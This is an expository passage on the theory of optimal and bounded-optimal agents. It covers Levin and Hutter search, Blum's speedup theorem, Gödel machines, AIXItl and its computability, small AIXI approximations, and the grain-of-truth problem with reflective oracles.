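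The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it run out. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunities incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. They accept that the term does not fit a chess program. It would also apply to an agent whose operators had permanently removed every lethal option, which might be a good outcome. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the dangerous situation to take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Neither version gives a timescale.

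One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. A strongly optimal agent would have to try, again and again. From this point of view, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable, even though it makes AIXI fail the criterion. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with concisely stating the dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

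Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of performing at least as well as a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When it acts itself, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee will in the limit perform at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help will fall to zero.

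The mentor can be far from optimal but has to be safe. In a simple test world where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee's guarantee is relative to its mentor, so two copies with different mentors may end up performing very differently in the same world.

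## Is there a fastest method for solving every problem?

Asymptotically optimal agents such as Inq can compute for as long as they need before each action. A real computer has limited time, so we also want to know whether one method can solve every problem about as fast as possible. The question is simplest for fully specified problems, such as factoring a large number, because the solver has nothing to learn about the world and only has to compute the answer.

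### Running every program at once

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a 600-digit number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. Levin's method runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computing time. It checks each answer that a program prints and stops at the first correct one. Most programs print nonsense or run forever, but they can't stall the search because each gets only its fixed share of the time.

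An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of fewer than i bits from the beginning for 2^(i − ℓ) steps, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program therefore gets 128 steps in phase 10, and a 9-bit program gets 2. In phase 11, each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

Suppose that a program p of ℓ(p) bits solves the problem in t_p steps, including the time to check its answer. Once the whole search has taken 2^ℓ(p) · t_p steps, p has had its t_p steps. Therefore

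search time ≤ 2^ℓ(p) · t_p

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody has written it. The factor depends on the program's length and stays the same as the problem grows. If some program can factor numbers in time that grows with the cube of the number of digits, then the running time of Levin's search grows no faster than that.

But the factor can be enormous, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit solver. If that solver needs a million steps, the search may need 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, which would take about 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

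Other schedules besides Levin's also have such a guarantee. A simpler method runs the first program at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that this method can be slower than Levin-style search only by a constant factor, because Levin-style search is itself a program on the list. This holds even though the simpler method seems to treat programs far down the list much worse. The same reasoning applies to any two universal searches, so the guarantee cannot single out one of them as the best.

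### Searching for proofs of speed

Levin's search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices, with n rows and n columns. Hutter therefore designed a method that looks for proofs that a program is correct and needs no check on individual answers. It starts from any correct program, however slow, and divides the computer's time between three processes:

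- One process gets 10 percent of the time. It generates all possible proofs in a formal system and looks for those showing that some program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
- Another process, also with 10 percent, calculates these time limits for the current input and keeps track of the lowest.
- The remaining 80 percent goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far. It gets 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each run starts afresh with whichever program then has the lowest limit.

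For every program p with a proven time limit t_p, Hutter showed that the total time on an input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. The first run long enough for p to finish has fewer than 2t_p steps, and that run and all earlier ones together have fewer than 4t_p. Since these runs get 80 percent of the computer's time, the total time is at most 4t_p/0.8 = 5t_p.

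The other two terms account for the time spent searching. d_p is 40 × 2^L, where L is the combined length in bits of the program and the formula for its time limit. If L is 100, d_p is about 5 × 10³¹. c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, it is on the order of 10³⁰⁹ steps. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous". A program that saves its list of proofs has to run the c_p steps only once, but no computer could complete that many.

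Matrix multiplication shows how strong the guarantee is in theory. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. Hutter compares it with Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method, with a computer-checked proof, that takes about n^(2.25 + ε) steps for any ε above zero, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If a formal proof exists that a program achieves this speed, Hutter's 2002 method will come within a factor of about five of it on large enough matrices, without any change to its code. For matrices of any practical size, though, Hutter's method would still be searching for proofs.

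Hutter also proved that one program can be both nearly the shortest and, up to the factor of five and the other two terms, the fastest. If we give the method the shortest program that provably solves the problem, the combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program and is as fast as before on large inputs. However, the formal system cannot prove that Hutter's method always gives correct answers. Such a proof would show that the system is free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself.

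### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967, Manuel Blum proved the speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable degree of speedup we choose, there is a problem for which every program can be sped up by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If the chosen speedup is exponential and a program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some large input, a faster program takes at most 1,000. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

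The proof constructs such a problem by numbering all programs and giving each a time limit on every input, with much tighter limits for higher-numbered programs. For each input, it picks the lowest-numbered program not already picked that finishes within its limit, and defines the correct answer to be different from that program's output. Any program that solves the problem must therefore exceed its limit on all but finitely many inputs, since otherwise the construction would eventually pick it and make its answer wrong.

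We can solve the problem by simulating the programs, and most of the time goes to the low-numbered ones because they have the most generous limits. If we had a table listing which of the first thousand programs the construction ever picks, and when, we could skip simulating those programs and finish much sooner. A table for the first million would save even more time. Each table is finite, so some program contains it, but no general method can work out what the tables contain.

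Blum's result is compatible with Hutter's theorem because Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven time limit. Applied to one of Blum's problems, Hutter's method is itself a program that solves it, so some other program is exponentially faster. That program must lack at least one of these proofs, because otherwise Hutter's method would be slower than it by at most a constant factor and a constant number of steps. Blum's faster and faster programs still exist, but from some point on nobody can prove in the chosen system both that they are correct and that they run within a given time limit.

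So some problems have no fastest program. But Blum's problems are artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary tasks such as sorting a list are among them.

### A machine that rewrites itself

Hutter's proof search stays the same however long it runs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a design that could improve its own search. A Gödel machine starts with any program for earning rewards and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and any assumptions about its environment. When it proves that a particular rewrite of its code would lead to more expected reward than continuing to search, it makes that rewrite. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof search.

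The value of continuing to search includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. So a proof that the machine should switch now, even for a small improvement, also shows that waiting for a larger one would be worse. Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite "globally optimal", assuming the axioms are consistent.

One drawback of requiring a proof is the time it takes to find one. Going through all proofs in order of length takes exponentially long, so Schmidhuber applies Levin's idea to short programs that write proofs. If such a program consists of 20 instructions, each from a set of 64, the search can still take about 64²⁰, or 10³⁶, times as long as running that program alone. But some proofs may be easy to find. For example, the machine doesn't have to calculate its exact future reward to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work.

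The other drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one, even with unlimited computing power. Some combinations of environment and goal make it impossible to prove that any rewrite would help. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass up improvements whose proofs are too long for it.

Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. Neural networks are a good counterexample, because engineers have improved them for years by testing changes and keeping those that work, even though "we have no real idea" why they are as powerful as they are, as Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A Gödel machine could do the same only if it could prove from its axioms that the test results justified the change. Its optimality is therefore relative to its axioms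 and its initial search, much as AIXI's is relative to its prior.

### How experience shortens the search

Levin's factor of 2^ℓ depends on the number of bits needed to specify a good solver, which experience can reduce. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, trace this idea to Solomonoff. Someone who has solved many related problems can build a new solution from familiar parts, and a search that gives those parts short codes will reach the solution much sooner.

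The table shows what this would mean for the solver that needs a million steps, on the same computer with 10¹⁸ steps per second.

| Bits needed to specify the solver | Levin's factor | Longest possible search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 second |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 millionth of a second |

Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speedup from past data is 2^I, where I is the number of bits by which the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. Data that shortens it by 10 bits, for instance, can make the search about a thousand times faster.

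They also extend Levin's method to language models, which assign a probability to each step of a chain of reasoning. If a chain of 1,000 steps solves the problem and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, a suitable search will find it within about two billion steps. Asking the model for one complete chain after another can be much slower, because some chains never end. It is better to keep several attempts open and divide the time between them.

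Learning matters here only because time is limited. A chess program that could search every possible continuation would find the best move without any training. Achille and Soatto warn that a system with ample computing power and no penalty for slowness could therefore score perfectly on tests by brute force, without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

The speedup from past tasks is also limited. If a 50-bit program describes the process that generates the tasks, the solver can learn only those 50 bits from past tasks, which can make it at most about 10¹⁵ times faster. If the tasks followed Solomonoff's universal prior, the solver would have almost nothing to learn, because a few lines of code can define that prior.

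Achille and Soatto think that real tasks escape this limit. Their argument relies on Hilberg's conjecture that the information one stretch of human text gives about the next grows without end as both get longer. The conjectured growth is roughly with the square root of their length, so stretches four times as long would share about twice as much information. If the same holds for the tasks we care about, an agent will always have something useful left to learn, however much experience it has.

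This theory covers only tasks with a reliable way to check answers, and a real training method may not reach the maximum speedup of 2^I. But the theory does show that little of a universal solver's speed comes from the search procedure, because every row of the table uses Levin's schedule and only the solver's knowledge changes.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

To know that a method is close to the fastest possible, we need to prove a floor, a time below which no program can solve the problem. Some floors are easy to prove. For example, a program that finds the largest number in an unsorted list must read every entry, because any entry it skipped could be the largest.

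For harder problems, the proved minimum numbers of steps are very low. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment makes the formula true. For programs whose memory grows more slowly than any fixed power of the input's length n, the best minimum that Buss and Williams report in *Limits on Alternation-Trading Proofs for Time-Space Lower Bounds* is about n^1.80 steps, and they prove that the standard kind of argument cannot prove a higher minimum. For an input of length 1,000, that is roughly 250,000 steps, while trying all assignments of 100 variables takes about 10³⁰ steps.

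Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that computer scientists lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds on running time, so they relied on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. Decades of failed attempts to find faster algorithms supported these assumptions. Beame noted in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for satisfiability barely improved on brute force in the worst case, and he considered it reasonable to conjecture that the problem is really that hard.

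One widely used assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", that must all hold. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for n variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the number of steps needed.

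The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated algorithm that needs about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and that other researchers quickly posted simpler proofs. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had independently found the core of another such algorithm on October 16, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

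But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the faster of its two algorithms tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a formula. Hutter asked in 2002 whether the search for the asymptotically fastest programs would usually lead to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size, and this algorithm is another example where it did.

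The refutation also has limited consequences in theory. It removes support for many results that assumed the hypothesis, but those results may still be true. As Computational Complexity explains, the new algorithm doesn't speed up solving the travelling salesman problem, which is finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, so the best known methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

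Some assumed limits may still hold. In 2016, Fortnow named a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture as assumptions that nobody was likely to disprove soon. The refutation disproved the first. The second, which implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate solutions if P and NP differ, turned out to be true, and Computational Complexity reported that a proof was among OpenAI's results that same month. So the failure of many experts to find a better algorithm is some evidence that none exists, but it is much weaker than a proof.

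The best-known question about such limits, whether P equals NP, is still open. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method for finding one exists.

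In December 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that P and NP are probably different, and that a proof is unlikely within a lifetime, by people or by machines. Such a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network of manageable size. Even an answer might matter little in practice, because an algorithm showing that P equals NP could be too slow to use, and if the two differ, existing programs could still handle the cases people care about.

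Levin's search, published in 1973, is at most a constant factor slower than the best program for solving an NP problem. If P equals NP, it therefore already solves these problems in polynomial time whenever a solution exists. But if the shortest program that runs in polynomial time is 200 bits long, the constant factor is about 10⁶⁰.

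## What is the best agent that a given computer can run?

Multiplying an algorithm's running time by 10⁶⁰ doesn't change how that time grows with the size of the problem, but it makes the algorithm impossible to run on any real computer. An agent also has to act in time. A chess program that always finds the right move still loses if it needs 10⁵⁰ times longer than the clock allows. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed starting from the machine and asking which of the programs it can run performs best.

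### A best program always exists

Suppose we fix a machine and a set of environments, each with its own probability. The value of a program is its average score when the machine runs it in these environments, including any loss from computing for too long. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the machine has a higher value.

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. The number of programs it could hold has about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one gets the best average result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. The argument gives no practical way to find that program.

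Earlier researchers had tried to weigh the benefits of thinking against the time it takes, separately for each decision. But working out how long to think also takes time, and it can be harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because the designer can compare whole programs before the agent starts.

### How the best program depends on the machine

Russell and Subramanian describe a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three rules for choosing an answer. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best answer it has ready.

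| Time available | Best rule on this machine | Best rule on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Quick (0.2) | Slow (0.7) |
| 6 seconds | Medium (0.5) | Slow (0.7) |
| 8 seconds | Slow (0.7) | Slow (0.7) |
| Random, from 0 to 10 seconds | Medium (0.25) | Slow (0.455) |

In the last row, the medium rule finishes in time on half of the letters, so it earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow rule finishes on 30 percent and earns 0.21. Doubling the machine's speed lets the slow rule finish on 65 percent, which makes it the better choice.

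When deadlines are random, running several rules in turn can also work better than running just one. In a simulation with 40 possible rules and about six letters a minute, the best sequence scored about 7 percent higher than the best single rule on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent with limited resources should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

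The best program may even be little more than a collection of special tricks. Suppose a machine has to multiply two-digit numbers and has room for either a table of 20 answers or a general multiplication routine, which finishes in time on half of the questions. If 90 percent of the questions are in the table, the table scores 0.9 and the routine 0.5. If all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers are equally common, the routine still scores 0.5, but the table scores only about 0.002. Russell and Subramanian accept this consequence and agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett was discussing how a university department might select its PhD students.

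### Allowing for a faster machine

A program that is best only for one machine and one mix of tasks is a poor candidate for a general best agent. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed. A program l meets it if there is some number k such that, for every rival program l′ and all sufficiently complex environments,

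V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here M is the original machine, kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is a program's lowest value across all environments of complexity n. So l may need a faster machine than the programs it is compared with, but the same speedup k must be enough for every comparison.

Under this standard, a single program can handle every kind of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three rules above, it first runs nothing, then the quick rule twice, then the slow rule. If the deadline is random, this program earns only 0.16 on the original machine, while the best program there earns 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, it earns about 0.55.

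The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival needs t seconds on the original machine. One of the deadlines lies between t and 2t, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times as fast therefore completes them within t seconds.

This is only a partial solution to the problem of finding a general best design. The universal program works for any deadline, but only for one kind of task, and someone must already have found a good program for each deadline. The standard also puts no upper limit on k. Levin's universal search meets it too for any problem that has easily checked answers and a program that is fastest up to a constant factor, although k may be about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit solver.

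Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs remain good over a fairly wide range of machines. They exclude machines so small that every change in size matters, and machines so powerful that they can calculate the right decision. They have no proof of this, and learning makes it less certain. A small program that learns may have no stable best form, because it would have to keep rewriting itself as parts of it went out of date.

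### Cutting AIXI down to size

Another approach is to start from an ideal agent and limit its computation. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) does this with AIXItl, which competes with all programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program estimates its own expected reward, because no computer can calculate the true value under AIXI's prior. Before each action, AIXItl runs every program that provably never overestimates this value and follows the one with the highest estimate.

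1. Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never rates itself above its true expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
2. At each step, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps. Any program that fails to finish gets a rating of 0.
3. It takes the action that the program with the highest rating recommends.

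AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that meets these conditions, and its behaviour approaches AIXI's as the limits grow. But a rating is only a guaranteed minimum of what a program would earn. If one program is rated 0.5 and another 0.3, AIXItl follows the first, even if the second would earn 0.8. It also excludes every good program that lacks a short enough proof.

Each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds per action, even if every program took only one step. The search for proofs takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, as in Hutter's search for the fastest program.

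AIXItl also uses about 2^l times as much computation as the programs it is compared with. On a machine that can spend 10¹⁸ steps on each action, it could consider 40-bit programs that take about 900,000 steps each. A bounded-optimal program for the same machine could be millions of bits long and use all 10¹⁸ steps. So AIXItl's guarantee does not make it the best agent for the machine it runs on. Hutter calls AIXItl only a first step, and expects that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality will be very difficult. He also accepts that practical systems should include special-purpose methods from the start.

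### How far AIXI is from being computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter work out how difficult AIXI is to compute. A problem that is not computable may still be limit computable, which means a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. Problems above this level require an imaginary device, such as one that determines whether any given program will stop. Leike and Hutter think an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

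As with Solomonoff's predictor, no choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. If AIXI were computable, a program could simulate a world that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts like AIXI, and 1 forever after its first deviation. In that world, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But its prior gives this world some fixed weight, so AIXI would eventually prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

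Approximate versions are easier, as the upper limits that Leike and Hutter prove show:

| Agent | Exact version | Within a fixed margin of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Original AIXI, endless future | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |
| Original AIXI, fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Revised AIXI, endless future | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
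| Agent that knows its world, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

The exact versions are harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, either is fine, but it can be impossible to confirm that they are equal. Allowing a small margin of error removes the need to confirm it.

Another problem with the original definition is that, with an endless future, it counts only rewards in worlds that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised version chooses the first because it counts all rewards. It is also one level easier to compute.

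For some universal machines, the levels for AIXI in the last column cannot be any lower. Even a limit-computable agent is of little direct use. We can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, but unlike with the mail sorter's rules, we don't know how good that answer is.

### Memorising the opening moves

Computable agents can still score as close to AIXI as we like by looking up its actions in a table. Leike and Hutter use the same kind of table to imitate an agent that minimises reward. At γ = 0.99, a program that stored AIXI's action for every possible history of up to 459 steps would score within 0.01 of the maximum.

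No computable agent is the best by this measure, because for any such agent, a program with a long enough table scores higher. A limit on program length makes the number of candidates finite again, so a best one exists.

However, nobody could build such a table. With only two possible responses per step, it would need about 10¹³⁸ entries, and no general method can calculate AIXI's actions to fill them in. The agent could also act at random from step 461 onwards and keep its high score. The score is discounted from the first step, so it gives these later steps almost no weight, even though the steps just after 460 matter as much to the agent when it reaches them as the first steps did at the start.

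### Worlds where good planning is fast

Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that limiting the time or memory of the programs in Solomonoff's prior usually gives agents that are computable but still far too slow. For some narrower classes of worlds, an agent can learn to act almost optimally in polynomial time. The basic example is a Markov decision process with few states, where the agent always sees the current state, and the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Some larger worlds are also manageable if a limited set of features captures how they behave.

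These results assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Without this assumption, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if the agent has only a few small, deterministic worlds to consider. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can handle all such cases. Kosoy considers it conceivable that a fast method could still guarantee some fraction of the best value.

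Another limitation is that realistic worlds have too many states. A world of 100 objects, each in one of two conditions, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. The number of candidate worlds grows just as quickly. Aslanides and colleagues calculated that a 6 × 6 grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to hold in memory. In one version of their experiments, they gave the agent the layout but not the location of the reward, which leaves 36 possibilities on such a grid. In another, the agent kept separate beliefs about each tile. Both versions work because the programmers built in knowledge about grids.

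The priors in these results also usually don't assign higher probability to simpler worlds. Kosoy is looking for a language that yields a prior that does, can describe the real world, and keeps planning time polynomial in the length of the description. One candidate describes worlds as combinations of parts that do not affect one another and processes that run on different time scales. An agent can find the best policy for such a world in polynomial time, but in 2023 Kosoy still listed proofs about how quickly it could learn as future work. Kosoy also finds it plausible that neural networks such as transformers already learn with a suitable prior.

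Even with a suitable language, an agent with limited computing power can usually consider only worlds that take little computation to simulate, and the real world is probably not one of them. A proof that the agent does well in every world it considers may therefore not apply to the real one. Researchers have a rich theory of prediction when the true world is not among those considered, but they understand this situation much less well for agents that act.

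### Trials of small approximations

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, tested a small version of AIXI called MC-AIXI. It predicts each bit from the most recent bits, using a weighted mixture of many short-memory models. Each prediction takes time proportional to the length of the memory, but the agent cannot learn a pattern that depends on anything further back, even if a very short program could generate that pattern. MC-AIXI chooses actions by simulating a sample of possible futures.

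In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee compare MC-AIXI with a small version of AIQI, their agent, which predicts its own returns instead of modelling the world. On each task, both agents used the same type of predictor and the same memory length.

| Task | Memory | Steps ahead | Futures MC-AIXI simulates per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 32 bits | 4 | 200 |
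| Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards | 42 bits | 2 | 200 |
| Reaching a goal on a 4 × 4 grid | 96 bits | 12 | 40 |

Over eight runs of each of the three tasks, AIQI did better than MC-AIXI for the same running time. AIQI does not simulate futures, so it can act and learn much more often. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee had made MC-AIXI's runs shorter than in the 2011 settings and used fewer simulations on the grid. They note that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, so AIQI's advantage depends on how much time the machine has.

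A much simpler program can match either agent at rock-paper-scissors. The opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is therefore to play paper right after losing to rock, and to play scissors in every other round. This wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter. A program that contains only this rule plays perfectly from the first round, but it is useless at poker.

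## Can one agent be best when the world contains other agents like it?

The opponent in those rock-paper-scissors trials followed one simple rule and never learned. An opponent that is itself a capable learner creates a new problem, because the guarantees for AIXI, Thompson sampling and Inq assume that the true world is among those the agent considers. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI, so it doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that nothing then ensures that the first agent's predictions will converge to the truth.

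Agents on real computers have the same difficulty, because simulating a rival whose computer is equally fast can use up all their time. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, Alice enters an infinite loop.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If the matcher is a deterministic program, a mismatcher with a copy of it can win every round by running the copy on the history so far and showing the opposite of its output.

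A different matcher could run the same simulation, work out what this mismatcher will show, and win every round. So for every computable deterministic matcher, there is a computable mismatcher that always beats it but always loses to some other computable matcher. No computable deterministic matcher therefore does best against all computable opponents. This is the same argument Putnam made about prediction, except that here the opponent gains by choosing the moves that defeat the matcher.

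Random play guarantees a minimum average result but cannot exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In matching pennies, a matcher that tosses a fair coin wins half of the rounds on average against any opponent, even one that has its source code, as long as the opponent cannot see the toss in advance. But it wins only half even against an opponent that always shows heads. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses paper after noticing that the opponent usually chooses rock. If the opponent plays rock 60 percent of the time and the other two moves 20 percent each, paper wins 60 percent of rounds and loses 20 percent, while random play wins a third and loses a third.

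### A grain of truth

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who try to learn each other's strategies in an endlessly repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the others' strategies, and always plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They called this small weight a "grain of truth".

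The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs about one another. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from that class.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best replies to their own members. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the game repeats forever and the class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the version that never defects first. If a player knew that its opponent would first defect at step 10, its best reply would be to defect from step 9, which is also in the class.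 A player who is unsure when its opponent will defect also has a best reply in the class, so two such players reach an equilibrium. The equilibrium may be poor, since they might end up defecting forever and getting 1 each per step instead of 2.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to this class, the enlarged class no longer contains the best reply to it. We could add the missing reply, but that changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may also be missing. For about twenty years, theorists had only small examples and several proofs that a large class could not have various desirable properties all at once.

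### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle.

A reflective oracle can answer queries about a program's own output without contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle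 answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. If it expects a value of 0.6 from heads and 0.5 from tails, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. The oracle answers yes, so the agent shows heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomise its answer.

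When two such agents that know each other's programs play one round of matching pennies, the oracle's only consistent answers make both agents show each side half of the time. If the answers made the matcher show heads more than half of the time, the mismatcher would do better with tails and always show tails. The matcher would then do better with tails too, which contradicts the assumption.

Leike and colleagues studied the class of policies that a program can follow with the help of a reflective oracle. They proved that this class includes every computable policy and also the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. Each agent can therefore assign some probability to facing opponents as powerful as itself. An impossibility theorem by the economist John Nachbar does not apply to this class because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic substitute within it.

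Another impossibility result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, relies on the fact that a rational player randomises in matching pennies only if heads and tails have exactly the same value. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, an exact tie has probability zero, so rational players stop randomising and can no longer all predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence on the agents' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the conflict, but it makes the solution depend on very precise coordination.

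### What such agents learn to do

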